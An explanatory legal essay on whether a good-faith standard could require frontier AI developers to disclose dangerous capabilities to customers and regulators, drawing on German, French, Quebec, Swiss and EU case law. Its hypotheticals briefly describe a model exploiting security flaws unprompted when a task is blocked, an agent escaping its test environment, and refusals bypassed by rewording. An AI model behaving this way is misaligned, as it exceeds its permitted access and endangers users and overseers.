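# Good faith as a legal standard for how AI developers treat regulators and the public

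## What does good faith mean in law, and why apply it to AI developers?

Good faith is a standard of honest, fair and considerate conduct that many legal systems impose on people who deal with one another. It is strongest in continental Europe, where most civil codes contain a general good-faith provision and judges have used it to make parties disclose facts, cooperate, and honor expectations they have created. Nearly all of this law developed around contracts. A newer question is whether the same standard could govern how AI companies treat regulators and the public. For instance, it is unsettled whether good faith would require a company to disclose, before anyone asks, that it has found an unreleased model can help carry out a serious cyberattack.

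Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are usually called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each publishes a safety framework, which describes how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities (those that could contribute to severe harm, such as through weapons or cyberattacks) and what it will do if it finds them. The regulators are newer than the companies. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. In California, a 2025 statute, SB 53, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report the most serious incidents to the state's emergency services office.

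### Honest belief and fair conduct

Lawyers use "good faith" to mean two different things. Subjective good faith is an honest state of mind, while objective good faith is a standard of conduct. Suppose a man knows that his cellar floods most winters but forgets to tell the buyer when he sells his house. He acted in subjective good faith because he never meant to hide the flooding. He still fell short of objective good faith, because a fair and considerate seller who knew about it would have told the buyer.

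*The Concept of Good Faith* (Hesselink, 2010) places subjective good faith mainly in property law, where it protects someone who buys goods without knowing, or having reason to know, that the seller did not own them. The general provisions in the codes concern objective good faith. German lawyers have a separate term for the objective kind, *Treu und Glauben*, while the French *bonne foi* covers both, and English lawyers tend to think only of the subjective kind. The difference matters for AI developers because a company that withheld a worrying test result, sincerely thinking it unimportant, has done nothing wrong under a subjective test, whereas under an objective test a court can ask whether a fair-minded developer would have passed the result on.

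The *Draft Common Frame of Reference* (2009) is a model code written by European scholars under the editors von Bar, Clive and Schulte-Nölke, and no legislature has enacted it. It gives the most compact modern definition of good faith and fair dealing, describing them as conduct marked by "honesty, openness and consideration" for the interests of the other party to the transaction or relationship. Such consideration does not require self-sacrifice. In 2010, the English High Court held that a contractual promise of good faith did not oblige either side to give up its own interests, only to let both enjoy the benefits they expected from the deal.

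### How a court gets a duty out of a general clause

Civil-law systems, which cover most of continental Europe and Latin America, rest on comprehensive codes that a legislature enacts and judges apply. Common-law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, developed much of their private law through court decisions. The difference is smaller in practice, since civil-law judges also follow past decisions and common-law countries pass many statutes. But because civil-law systems rely on codes, and drafters cannot foresee every dispute, the codes need general clauses, which are provisions left open for courts to fill in. Section 242 of the German Civil Code, a single sentence, requires a debtor to perform as good faith demands, taking common practice into account. The Swiss code has a broader rule that requires every person to act in good faith when exercising rights and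 performing obligations, and denies protection to the manifest abuse of a right.

Neither sentence mentions cellars, deadlines or disclosure. Courts supply that content through a process German lawyers call concretisation. A judge decides what good faith required in one dispute, scholars group similar decisions, and later judges reason from those groups rather than from the clause alone. Hesselink finds that most European systems use good faith for the same purposes: interpreting what the parties agreed, adding duties they left out, and correcting results that would be abusive. The most common added duties are loyalty, care for the other side's person and property, cooperation, and the duty to inform, which varies considerably between countries.

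The German doctrine of *Verwirkung*, which Ranieri (2012) describes in *Good Faith*, illustrates how courts apply good faith. A creditor with a valid claim does not pursue it for years, and his conduct leads the debtor to conclude that he has dropped it. No deadline has expired, so by the letter of the law he can still sue, but the courts hold that he has lost the right because enforcing it now would betray reliance that he induced. German courts reasoned similarly about contracts whose basis had collapsed after the First World War, and in 2002 the legislature codified the rule from those cases in a separate section. Ranieri accordingly treats the good-faith clause as a stage in the development of new, independent rules.

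Good faith began as a matter of Roman court procedure. If a Roman had made a formal spoken promise, the judge held him strictly to its words, though a separate defence against fraud and abuse softened the worst results. For sale and other informal contracts, the judge instead decided what the debtor owed according to *bona fides*, which meant the performance he had promised and everything else necessary to achieve the contract's purpose. Medieval merchants eagerly adopted the principle. *Good Faith in European Contract Law* (Zimmermann and Whittaker, 2000) quotes the jurist Baldus as saying that good faith "is much required of those, who trade most". The principle then passed into the German code of 1900, the Swiss code of 1912 and, in its fullest form, the Dutch code of 1992, which allows a judge to set aside a contractual or even a statutory provision if applying it would be unacceptably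 unfair. French and Italian courts held back from using it for most of the twentieth century, largely, according to Ranieri, because their jurists feared an overly powerful judiciary.

English law never adopted a general duty of good faith, though it often reaches similar results through narrower doctrines. Insurance is the one long-standing exception. In *Carter v Boehm* (1766), Lord Mansfield reasoned that usually only the insured knows the facts that determine the insurer's risk, so the insured must volunteer them.

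### The information gap

Mansfield's reasoning is close to the main argument for extending good faith to AI. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe is in roughly the same position as the underwriter. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why that position is worse than in most industries. A regulator or an academic can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart, and predict its behaviour from public science. Patents historically forced inventors to publish how their devices worked. Trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements shield frontier models, outside researchers cannot afford to reproduce them, and even the people who train them cannot fully predict what they will do. Hadfield argues that what governments know is largely what the companies have chosen to disclose.

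That last claim was a little too strong even when it appeared, since the first European and Californian disclosure duties had begun to apply. It also fits models on sale less well, because anyone with an account can probe them, and many people do. The gap is widest for models that a developer is still training or uses only inside the company, where an outsider may not even know there is something to ask about. Officials with the power to demand documents can make only limited use of it if they don't know which documents exist.

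Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) start from the same information deficit in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the industry's critics are not the only ones who see the problem. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products. At the time they wrote, governments had nothing comparable for frontier AI.

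None of this yet shows that the remedy should be an open standard, and Hadfield's own proposal is a fairly ordinary rule. Developers would register their most advanced models with a national registry and confidentially disclose a fixed list of items: computing power, training data, number of parameters, the tests they ran, and what they know about the model's capabilities and risks. Incomplete or fraudulent disclosure would carry penalties. Most of these items are easy to check, but nobody outside the company can tell whether its account of what it knows is complete. A duty of good faith would matter mainly for that last item, which a company could answer with two guarded sentences or a full account.

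### Rules that age, standards that surprise

A speed limit is a rule, so the driver knows before setting out what is forbidden. "Drive with due care" is a standard, and a court decides exactly what it requires only after somebody has driven. Rules give better notice, but they also go out of date.

AI law already has examples of gaps in written rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 on the model of product-safety law, which meant sorting AI systems by their intended use. Early drafts, as Kolt and colleagues note, did not address general-purpose foundation models, and legislators had to make major revisions late in the process, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In the United States, an executive order under President Biden required developers to report safety-test results, at first for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (the threshold was lower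 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences). A general-purpose model trained with nine-tenths of that amount was exempt, however dangerous it was. The next administration rescinded the order.

A good-faith standard has no threshold that a developer can stay just below to avoid it. It also covers conduct its drafters did not foresee, such as accurately answering a regulator's question about the released version of a model while not mentioning a far more capable unreleased version. Supporters consider this the standard's main merit. But a developer may not have foreseen that the standard would apply either, and may learn what the law required only after breaking it.

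English lawyers have pressed that objection for decades. Roy Goode, a leading commercial lawyer whom Ranieri quotes, argued that businesses need predictable outcomes more than perfect justice, and that vague concepts of fairness would drive them to litigate elsewhere. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), Lord Ackner called a duty to negotiate in good faith "unworkable in practice". Both men had private disputes in mind, where the loser typically compensates the other side. The objection is stronger when a public authority can impose fines, because people should be able to know in advance what the state will punish. Courts in Nazi Germany and the Soviet bloc also badly misused the discretion that open clauses of this kind gave them.

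The usual answer to the vagueness of good faith is concretisation, in which courts give the standard specific content case by case. That is broadly what happened in German contract law, but it took a century and an enormous number of lawsuits. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and few of their disputes with regulators are likely to reach a final judgment, so case law alone would probably define the standard far too slowly. If good faith is to guide these companies, someone will have to write down early what it requires of them, in official guidance or in the statute itself.

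Hesselink reaches a similar conclusion from within the civil-law tradition. He argues that good faith has become so open in most European systems that it is no longer a norm but a "cover" under which judges make new rules while appearing only to apply the code. The rules made this way have nothing in common except the clause the judge cited. In the abstract to his chapter, he concludes that where a legal system openly accepts that judges make rules, a general clause is unnecessary and may do harm, since it lets courts avoid stating the rule they are applying. Many civil lawyers think this goes too far, but the argument is useful for anyone who wants to bring good faith into AI law, because the term settles very little until someone specifies which duties it covers.

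### The law as it stands, and three candidate duties

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 contains a general clause of good faith. Both impose specific duties, such as assessing severe risks and reporting certain incidents, and a developer that performs each duty has complied. The general clauses of the civil codes bind AI companies as they bind everyone, chiefly towards the other party to a contract. A business customer in Munich can already hold an AI supplier to *Treu und Glauben*. It is much less clear whether a regulator or a member of the public could do so, because in many legal systems good faith creates duties only between parties with a special relationship, meaning some prior legal or factual connection.

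A general duty of good faith owed by AI developers to regulators and the public is therefore a proposal that combines elements found elsewhere. Related proposals are meant to benefit other groups. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe duties of good faith and candour to the users of their AI assistants, by analogy with a trustee or other fiduciary, someone who holds power on another's behalf. Candour here means telling users the material facts they need to protect their own interests. This relationship is more demanding than ordinary good faith, and it does not extend to the AI Office.

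Good faith could plausibly require three duties of a frontier developer. One is candid disclosure, which means volunteering what the company knows about a model's dangerous capabilities, including the unfavourable parts, even if no one asks the right question. The closest legal parallels are the civil-law duty to inform and Mansfield's rule for insurance.

Good faith could also include cooperative reporting of incidents. This builds on the duty to cooperate and would cover prompt, full accounts of what went wrong, as well as near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A narrow reporting rule is most likely to leave out near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues described it, recorded only harms that had happened.

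The remaining candidate is keeping public commitments, especially those in a company's own safety framework. Good faith doctrine is unusually definite on this point. The *Draft Common Frame of Reference* treats acting inconsistently with one's earlier statements as contrary to good faith when the other party has reasonably relied on them to its detriment. A regulator might meet that test if it shelved a testing requirement because a developer had publicly promised to run the tests. A citizen who was reassured by the same promise would find it much harder to show any detriment.

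## What duties to disclose have civil-law courts drawn from good faith?

Candid disclosure has the longest record in private law of any duty that good faith might place on an AI developer. Courts in Germany, France and Quebec have had to decide when one side of a deal must tell the other something it never asked about. German judges developed the duty before the legislature codified it, and French legislators eventually gave it its own article. In a Quebec case about waterlogged ground under an electrical substation, the Supreme Court of Canada derived the duty from good faith. The facts of that case are unusually close to the position of an AI company and its customers.

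### Germany: duties before a contract exists

Section 242 of the German Civil Code, or BGB, governs how a debtor must perform. People who are still negotiating have nothing to perform yet, although that is when failing to disclose something usually causes harm. In 1861 the jurist Rudolf von Jhering argued that if someone's fault during the making of a contract led the other side to rely on a deal that then failed, that person should pay for what the other side lost by relying on it, but not for the profit it had hoped to make. Jhering called this *culpa in contrahendo*, or fault in contracting.

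At first, lawyers did not read any such doctrine into the BGB of 1900. Courts came to see its absence as a gap and used Jhering's idea to fill it. The legislature wrote the doctrine into the BGB in a reform that took effect on 1 January 2002. Iuscomp's *German Civil Code* ranks that reform as the most sweeping since the code came into force.

In the codified version, section 241(2) obliges each party to take account of the other's rights and interests. Section 311(2), in the translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, applies that duty from "the commencement of contract negotiations" and to "similar business contacts". Section 280 provides for damages. The special relationship that good faith usually requires can therefore exist long before anyone signs a contract. Under section 311(3), it can even bind someone outside the contract who claims "a particularly high degree of trust"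 and so substantially influences the deal. An AI developer whose engineers vouch for a model while a reseller negotiates with a hospital might be in that position. A stranger with no such contact has to rely on tort law, for instance section 826 on intentional harm.

None of these provisions mentions information, but courts have read a duty to disclose into the duty to consider the other side's interests. In *V ZR 72/11* (2013), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, considered a seller who had stated a building's rental income. It held that even if such figures are accurate, the seller must explain any special circumstances that make them give a false picture of what the building can earn, if those circumstances recognisably matter to the buyer's decision. An AI developer would face the same problem if it told a customer that its model refused 99% of harmful requests in testing,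 knowing that a simple rewording gets past most of the refusals.

A decade later the same court decided how prominent a disclosure has to be. A seller of property in a shared complex had given the buyer access to a data room, an online store of documents about the property. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Federal Court of Justice & Data Room Disclosure Requirements*, three days before the parties signed, the seller added the minutes of an owners' meeting held more than two years earlier. Taylor Wessing's *BGH tightens duty of disclosure of real estate sellers* (2023) reports that the minutes pointed to maintenance work that could cost the owners up to €50 million in total, and that the contract recorded that the buyer knew what the minutes contained. When the buyer later had to pay his share, he challenged the contract for deceit.

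The court held that the seller had to raise the matter "even without being asked", according to World Law Group's *Germany*. Putting information in a data room satisfies the duty only if the seller can justifiably expect the buyer to learn of the problem there, according to the holding reproduced in Reed Smith's *The data room*. Noerr's *Landmark decision by the German Federal Court of Justice on disclosure duties* (2023) adds that the seller must give a separate warning at least when the problem could cost the buyer a great deal and is hard to spot in the data, particularly if the seller already knows of it and could easily mention it. By that reasoning, a developer that describes a dangerous capability in one paragraph of a 200-page technical report, released just before signing, has probably not met its duty to disclose that capability to its customer.

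Not all German practitioners welcomed this. Louven, in *Caveat venditor*, accepts that a seller can in principle discharge the duty by letting the buyer carry out due diligence, but complains that the outcome now depends so much on the circumstances that sellers cannot tell whether they have done enough. This is a common objection to legal standards, and German lawyers raise it even though they have worked with one for generations.

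### France: a statutory duty and fraud by silence

Before 2016, French courts recognised a duty to inform only for certain contracts, and consumer statutes added others. A reform in February 2016 made the duty general (text in Dalloz Actualité's *Ordonnance n° 2016-131 du 10 février 2016*, 2016). Article 1104 now requires parties to negotiate, form and perform contracts in good faith. Article 1112-1 separately requires a party that knows something "decisive for the consent of the other" to disclose it if the other is "legitimately unaware" of it or trusts the first party (translation in French Business Law's *Article 1112-1 of the French Civil Code*).

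Decisive information must have a direct and necessary connection with the content of the contract or with the parties. Gouache Avocats' *The duty to communicate decisive information* reports that in May 2025 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, confirmed that the information must also have been decisive for the other party's consent. A model's ability to break into computer systems clearly relates to a contract to supply that model, but the trial judge decides whether a particular customer would have cared about it.

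The customer must first prove that the developer had a duty to disclose the information, and the developer must then prove that it did so. Proving the duty can be difficult for a customer who does not know what the developer's tests found. But the parties cannot limit or exclude the duty, even with a disclaimer in the terms of service. The main exception is for estimates of value, so a collector who recognises an underpriced painting can buy it without telling the owner what it is worth.

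The French consumer institute INC, in *La formation du contrat* (2016), describes this duty as independent of the good-faith duty in article 1104, so a claimant no longer needs to invoke the general clause. This fits Ranieri's view of good faith as a stage in the development of separate rules. It also gives lawmakers working on AI an example of turning the principle into a duty with a defined trigger, burden of proof and exceptions.

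Fraud by silence is a more serious wrong. Under article 1137, fraud includes tricks, lies and a party's intentional concealment of information that it knows to be decisive for the other. The seller who forgot to mention his flooding cellar could breach article 1112-1 without committing fraud. If he painted over the water stains and kept quiet, article 1137 would apply too. For an AI company, the distinction would depend largely on internal records, such as an email in which a manager decides to leave a test result out of a sales briefing.

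A breach of the duty to inform can lead to damages, and to annulment if the silence vitiated consent. In *n° 22-18.928* (2023), the Cour de cassation allowed annulment where a business had failed to inform a consumer about essential elements of the contract, even though the consumer code did not expressly provide for that remedy. Damages for misconduct in negotiations are narrower. The current text of article 1112, given in French Business Law, rules out compensation for the profits that the abandoned contract would have brought, or for the lost chance of earning them.

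### Bank of Montreal v. Bail

In May 1977 Hydro-Québec, the provincial electricity company, invited bids to build a substation in northern Quebec on the line from its James Bay dams. Bidders received a 1974 soil report that suggested fairly good ground. During the bidding, Hydro-Québec had its soil consultants run more tests. After hearing the results on 30 June, it tripled the planned thickness of the covering on the access road, from 18 inches to 54. Five days later it awarded the main contract, at a fixed price of about $10.7 million, to a joint venture of Bail and Sotrim, which subcontracted the excavation to Laprise.

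Laprise was in trouble within weeks. The consultants returned in August and advised raising the whole site by three feet, warning in a letter that groundwater could still make some excavations difficult. Hydro-Québec raised the site and told the contractor that bad ground was possible, but did not pass on the letter or the full report that followed in September. It blamed Laprise's methods for the trouble. At an internal meeting on 20 February 1978, its site coordinator said that the ditch walls could not be stabilised using the data in the plans. Two days later Hydro-Québec refused to pay for the extra drainage equipment. It agreed to pay in June, after the contractor had given up its claims over the soil.

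Laprise's earthworks cost almost five times its original bid, and it went bankrupt in 1980. Its bank, which had taken over its claims, sued the contractor over payment for the raised site. In February 1983, someone anonymously sent Laprise a plan from the undisclosed report, and the bank then sued Hydro-Québec. After 45 days of evidence, the trial judge found a "conspiracy of silence and deception" and awarded about $8.4 million. The Quebec Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 1989, reasoning that everyone on the site could see the ground was bad and that Laprise would have learned nothing new from the report.

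In *Banque de Montréal c. Bail Ltée* (1992), Justice Gonthier, writing for the Supreme Court of Canada, restored most of the award. He found that the appeal judges had no basis for replacing the trial judge's view of the witnesses, and that they had ignored the difference between what a crew learns from digging and what soil experts learn from boreholes. Hydro-Québec had to pay $6,438,674 plus interest. The Court struck out a further $2 million for the destruction of Laprise's business because nobody had proved that figure.

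Laprise had no contract with Hydro-Québec, so its claim had to rest on delict, the civil-law counterpart of tort. A party to a contract owes third parties the same reasonable conduct and good faith as it owes its partner. But the Court declined to give a claim to every outsider harmed by a breach of contract. The outsider has to show that the party failed to behave reasonably towards it. Gonthier contrasted two earlier cases. A contractor hired to maintain a provincial road in winter could be liable to drivers, because the contract plainly benefited them. An alarm company that failed to alert the fire brigade was not liable to its customer's insurer, because it had promised that service only to the customer. Laprise's position was closer to that of the drivers, because subcontractors are normal on large projects and the tender documents had expressly provided for them.

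For the duty itself, the Court adapted a definition by the French scholar Jacques Ghestin. A party must disclose information if:

- it actually knew the information, or the law presumes that it did;
- the information was of decisive importance to the other party;
- the other party could not find it out for itself, or legitimately relied on the first party to provide it.

The Court found these elements in every kind of duty to inform that Quebec law recognised, including the duty of manufacturers, who know or are presumed to know the dangers of their products. On large construction projects, how much a party must disclose also depends on who bears the risk, who has more expertise, and whether the contract keeps changing as the work proceeds.

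Quebec's lower courts have since applied the duty to physical hazards. Fasken (2023) describes a road project for which the transport ministry had reports that water quality in nearby wells was poor and that cutting through rock could contaminate them further. The ministry did not give the reports to its contractor, and the Superior Court held that it should have. According to Mondaq's *Construction Work, Blasting and Contamination of Artesian Wells*, the duty in that case ruled out ambiguous and incomplete information as well as false statements. BCF's *Ready to Bid* reports that Montreal's transit authority similarly had to tell bidders about a dangerous product it knew was on a work site.

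### The test applied to an AI developer

Suppose a developer sells access to its model to a software company in Montreal, which uses it to build an assistant that manages clients' computer networks. Before the sale, the developer's testers found that the model can discover and exploit unknown security flaws, and that it sometimes does so unprompted when an ordinary task is blocked. The developer did not mention this finding to the software company, which ran its own trial for a month and saw nothing unusual.

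A developer's knowledge is easy to establish if the testers wrote a report, since Hydro-Québec's liability also rested on documents in its own files. Knowledge is harder to establish if the result was ambiguous or the company never ran the test. If there was no test, a court could reasonably presume that the developer knew what a competent test would have revealed, by analogy with the presumed knowledge of a manufacturer. It would be harder to presume knowledge of everything a model can do.

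The customer would then have to show that the information was decisive. In *Bail*, the heads of both building firms testified that they would have insisted on renegotiating the contract, and the trial judge believed them. A company about to give a model control of its clients' networks could credibly say that it would have done the same or restricted the model's permissions, but a restaurant chain using the same model to translate menus probably could not.

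This element is also a serious weakness of private law as a safety tool, because some dangerous capabilities mainly threaten people outside the contract. If a model could help somebody design a pathogen, the menu translator and the network manager might both buy it anyway. The duty to inform protects a customer's decision, so it may not cover the information that matters most to the public.

On the third element, the developer would argue that the customer had access to the model and could have tested it. The Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument about Laprise's access to the site, but the Supreme Court rejected it. A month of ordinary use resembles digging in the mud at the site, since finding a rare and dangerous behaviour may take specialist staff, thousands of trials and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The developer would have a much better defence if it had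 clearly described the behaviour in documents that customers normally read.

The terms of service probably make the customer responsible for how it uses the model, and under *Bail* the party that bears a risk must look into it. But the Court added that the other party must not distort the assessment of that risk, by action or inaction. The difference in expertise also favours this customer, although a large bank with its own security testers could expect to be told less.

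The last consideration, a contract that keeps changing, may be the most useful one for AI. Hydro-Québec altered the project through dozens of change orders, and the Court concluded that the contract was in effect still being made, so the duty to disclose stayed as high as it is before signing. AI developers often update a model while customers keep using the same service. By analogy, a developer that discovered the hacking behaviour six months after the sale would have to report it then. The analogy is imperfect because Hydro-Québec's changes altered the work Laprise had to do, whereas a model update can leave the customer's price and obligations unchanged.

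The software company would have a strong claim, and its clients might have one too. Like Laprise, they have no contract with the developer, but the developer knew that the software company would build services for others. *Bail* extends the duty about that far down the supply chain. The Court acknowledged that a duty to inform can arise even when no contract is involved, but it did not explore when, and its reasoning does not settle what a company owes a regulator.

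Proof would be the practical obstacle. Laprise learned of the report only because of an anonymous envelope, almost six years after the work began. The Court held that the time limit for suing had not started until the plan arrived, so Hydro-Québec did not benefit from the delay, but this rule helps only claimants who eventually find out.

### What good faith does not require

Even in *Bail*, the Court warned that the duty to inform must not displace everyone's basic duty to look after their own affairs. In the Court's example, a novice who hires an experienced builder to put up a family house has practically no duty to inform the builder, who knows far more about building. Both parties can also be at fault. Miller Thomson describes a bridge-repair case in which Quebec's transport ministry had distorted the contractor's risk by omitting a soil survey, but the contractor had not acted prudently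 either.

A party that actually sees the other making a mistake, however, may have to say so. Mondaq's *Construction N.R.C. inc. vs. Loiselle inc. et al* recounts a 2019 judgment about a subcontractor that used the wrong unit of measurement in its bid. The judge called the error inexcusable but still found that the city and its engineers had breached good faith by failing to point it out. The city appealed, and BCF's later account of the case still lists pointing out a bidder's obvious mistake among a public client's obligations. An AI developer that reads a customer's deployment plan and realises it depends on a safeguard that does not work would be in a similar position.

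Legitimate secrets also limit the duty. The Supreme Court noted in *Bail* that the withheld documents were not expert reports prepared for litigation, which suggests it might have treated such reports differently. In France, anyone who misuses confidential information from negotiations is liable under article 1112-2, so a party can disclose something sensitive without losing all control over it. An AI developer has good reason to keep secret its training methods and the prompts that produce a dangerous behaviour. But it could usually warn a customer what its model can do, and under what conditions, without revealing those details, so secrecy is a poor reason to hide the danger.

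Good faith does not require generosity either. Hydro-Québec returned to the Supreme Court of Canada in *Churchill Falls (Labrador) Corp. v. Hydro-Québec* (2018), and this time it won. In 1969 it had agreed to buy most of the output of a hydroelectric plant in Labrador at fixed prices for 65 years, whether or not it needed the electricity. That commitment allowed the plant's owner to borrow the money to build it. Market prices later rose far above the contract price, and Hydro-Québec made enormous profits by reselling the power. The owner argued that good faith obliged Hydro-Québec to renegotiate the contract and share the profits.

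The Court disagreed by seven votes to one. Good faith can require a party to actively accommodate its partner's legitimate expectations, but cooperating "does not mean that one's own interests must be sacrificed". Courts cannot use good faith to punish reasonable conduct or redistribute honestly earned profits. Both companies were experienced and had negotiated the terms at length, and the plant's owner was still receiving everything the contract promised. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary, Justice Rowe dissented because he considered the contract relational, meaning a long-term arrangement that depends on continuing cooperation.

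An AI developer could rely on *Churchill Falls* if a customer demanded lower prices, free engineering help or a share of unexpected profits. The case would be a much weaker defence for silence about a known danger, because nobody in it had hidden anything and the parties had deliberately allocated the risk of price changes. In *Bail*, by contrast, Hydro-Québec got its substation by withholding facts that would have led Laprise to demand a different deal.

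The three systems place the duty in different parts of their law, but the triggers are similar.

| System | Trigger | What the party must do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: BGB sections 241(2) and 311(2) | Negotiations or similar business contact, and a fact that recognisably matters to the other side and is hard for it to spot | Raise the fact unasked, correct a misleading picture, and flag serious problems separately if the other side could easily miss them in the documents | Damages under section 280; the deceived party can also challenge the contract |
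| France: article 1112-1 | Knowledge of information decisive for the other's consent, when the other is legitimately unaware of it or trusts the first party | Provide the information, except for estimates of value; the parties cannot exclude the duty | Damages, and annulment if the silence vitiated consent |
| France: article 1137 | Intentional concealment of information that the party knows to be decisive | Refrain from obtaining consent through silence | Annulment and damages for fraud |
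| Quebec: good faith as applied in *Bail* | Actual or presumed knowledge, decisive importance, and the other's inability to find out or legitimate reliance | Disclose fully and without ambiguity, and keep doing so while the contract changes | Damages, which a subcontractor without a contract can also claim; the time limit can start at discovery |

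## Does good faith bind a company when it deals with a regulator?

A company has a legal relationship with its regulator even though they have no contract. A statute gives the regulator powers over the company, and the company may have to apply to it for permits or answer its questions. Some civil-law countries consider this relationship enough to create a duty of good faith, and have written that duty into their public law. A company that breaches it there may lose some legal protection but seldom faces a penalty. EU law imposes a firmer duty to cooperate with investigators, although the EU's courts did not derive it from good faith.

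### Switzerland, Italy and Germany

The broadest version is article 5(3) of the Swiss *Federal Constitution* (Swiss Confederation, 1999), which reads, "State institutions and private persons shall act in good faith." The German text uses *Treu und Glauben*, the same phrase as the civil codes. Swiss courts had applied good faith in public law well before 1999. They treated the Civil Code's good-faith rule as one instance of a principle that applies throughout the legal order, and the constitution later put that principle in writing.

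Article 5(3) sets no penalty, and article 5(1) limits the state to what the law authorises, so an authority would need a more specific statute to fine an evasive company. Swiss courts mostly use the duty of good faith to stop people from benefiting from unfair conduct. For example, a party that notices a procedural mistake and keeps quiet, hoping to use it on appeal if the decision goes badly, generally loses the right to object. An AI company that saw an official misread its test results and said nothing might have similar trouble relying on the misreading later. It is much less clear that article 5(3) alone would oblige the company to submit the results.

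Since 2020, Article 1(2-bis) of Italy's Law 241/1990, the general statute on administrative procedure, has based relations between citizens and the public administration on collaboration and good faith. The wording binds both sides but specifies no sanction for either. Its best-known use so far has favoured private parties. In 2021 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, cited it in explaining when an authority must compensate someone who relied on a favourable decision that a court later annulled. The person must have reasonably believed the decision was lawful, so anyone who should have seen an obvious defect cannot claim compensation.

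German law is more specific about how facts are established. Section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires the authority to investigate on its own initiative. Under section 26(2), the parties should help, in particular by stating the facts and evidence they know. The legislature chose "should" deliberately, since the same subsection says that any further duty, such as a duty to testify, exists only where another statute creates it.

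The authority therefore cannot use section 26(2) to punish a party for keeping silent, but silence can still hurt the party's case. The authority only has to investigate as far as it reasonably can, and it may draw conclusions when a party fails to explain something that only that party knows. A party seeking a permit may then not get one. German lawyers call this an *Obliegenheit*, a burden that nobody can force a party to meet but that it must meet to keep an advantage.

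An *Obliegenheit*, a requirement a party must meet to gain or keep a legal benefit, works well when a company needs something from the regulator. A drug manufacturer that withholds trial data does not get its drug approved. But a frontier developer does not need a licence to release a general-purpose model in the EU, so a regulator there has no approval to refuse and needs another way to deter developers from withholding information.

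### What the authority owes in return

Courts have developed the authority's duty of good faith much further than the company's. Article 9 of the Swiss constitution gives everyone a right to good-faith treatment by the state, and most European legal systems protect legitimate expectations. If an authority leads someone to rely on its word, it may have to keep its word or compensate them, even if it made a mistake.

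In the 1950s, an official assured a widow in East Germany that she would receive a pension if she moved to West Berlin. She moved and received it, until the authority discovered that she had never met the legal conditions. In 1956 a Berlin appeal court ruled in her favour because she had rearranged her life in reliance on the assurance. Before that ruling, German authorities had generally been free to withdraw unlawful benefits.

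To decide whether the protection applies, Swiss courts ask whether the authority was competent or appeared to be, whether the person could have noticed the error, and whether the person took steps that are hard to undo. The EU's courts require precise and unconditional assurances from an authorised source, so a friendly remark by an AI Office official at a conference would not be enough.

The German Administrative Procedure Act also makes this protection depend on candour. Under section 48, people cannot rely on a favourable decision if they obtained it with information that was incorrect or incomplete in an important respect. The standard is objective, so it generally makes no difference whether they knew that the information was incomplete.

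Suppose a developer asks a regulator whether an update to its model requires a new risk assessment. The regulator says no, in writing, and the developer releases the update. If the developer disclosed that the update doubled the model's success rate on hacking tests, it has a good argument that the regulator must stand by its answer. Under the German rule, that argument fails if the developer left this out. This gives a company that wants regulatory certainty a selfish reason to be candid, but it gives a company no reason to ask in the first place if it would rather not.

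### *Orkem* and active cooperation

The leading EU case on cooperating with an investigator comes from competition law. In the 1980s the European Commission suspected several thermoplastics producers of fixing prices. It inspected company offices and then sent written questions to a French chemicals group, CdF Chimie, which did not answer them. On 9 November 1987 the Commission adopted a decision ordering CdF Chimie to reply. The company, by then called Orkem, asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision, arguing that the Commission was forcing it to incriminate itself. France intervened in support of the Commission (Court of Justice, *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia de 18 de octubre de 1989*, 1989).

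The Court found no right to silence that Orkem could rely on. The competition regulation did not contain one, national laws generally gave it only to individuals accused of a crime, and the Court read the human rights treaties in a similarly narrow way. It held that a company under investigation must cooperate actively, which includes handing over all the information it has on the subject. The Commission could insist on facts and existing documents even if they would help prove that the company had broken the law.

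But the Court also held that the Commission must not destroy a company's ability to defend itself. The Commission had asked Orkem for details of every "step or concerted measure" that the producers might have considered or taken to support the price initiatives (*Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*). Orkem could not have answered without admitting that it had taken part in price-fixing. The Court struck out questions of this kind but upheld those about who had met, where and when, as well as the demand for documents about the meetings. In a parallel case brought by Solvay and decided the same day, the Court of Justice (1989) likewise held that the Commission cannot compel a company to admit an infringement that the Commission has to prove.

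The European Court of Human Rights recognised a broader right against self-incrimination in *Funke v France* (1993), but the EU's courts kept the *Orkem* rule for companies. In a 2001 judgment, the EU's lower court reasoned that an absolute right to silence would give companies more than they need to defend themselves and would unjustifiably hinder the Commission. Individuals now have more protection than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice allowed a man accused of insider dealing to refuse to answer questions that could establish his liability, but said this did not excuse delaying tactics.

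Under *Orkem*, an AI regulator could require a developer to say when an agent left its test environment, which outside systems it reached, and who in the company knew, and to hand over the logs and internal emails. It could not require the developer to agree that its risk assessment was inadequate. Some questions would be harder to classify, because under the AI Act the failure to assess a risk can itself be the infringement. A developer could answer "Which tests did you run before 1 June?" with facts, but answering "Why did you fail to test for this?" would come close to confessing.

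The same distinction would suit a good-faith duty, because a regulator trying to prevent harm mainly needs the facts and can usually judge for itself whether the company broke the law.

However, the duty of active cooperation in competition cases is narrower than a duty of candour. According to a judgment reproduced by CVCE, the Commission must tell a company the subject and purpose of an investigation, partly so that the company can judge how far its duty to cooperate extends. The duty therefore begins with an investigation and covers only its subject. Under *Orkem*, a developer that discovers a dangerous capability nobody is investigating would not have to disclose it unless another rule required it.

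### Cooperation under the AI Act

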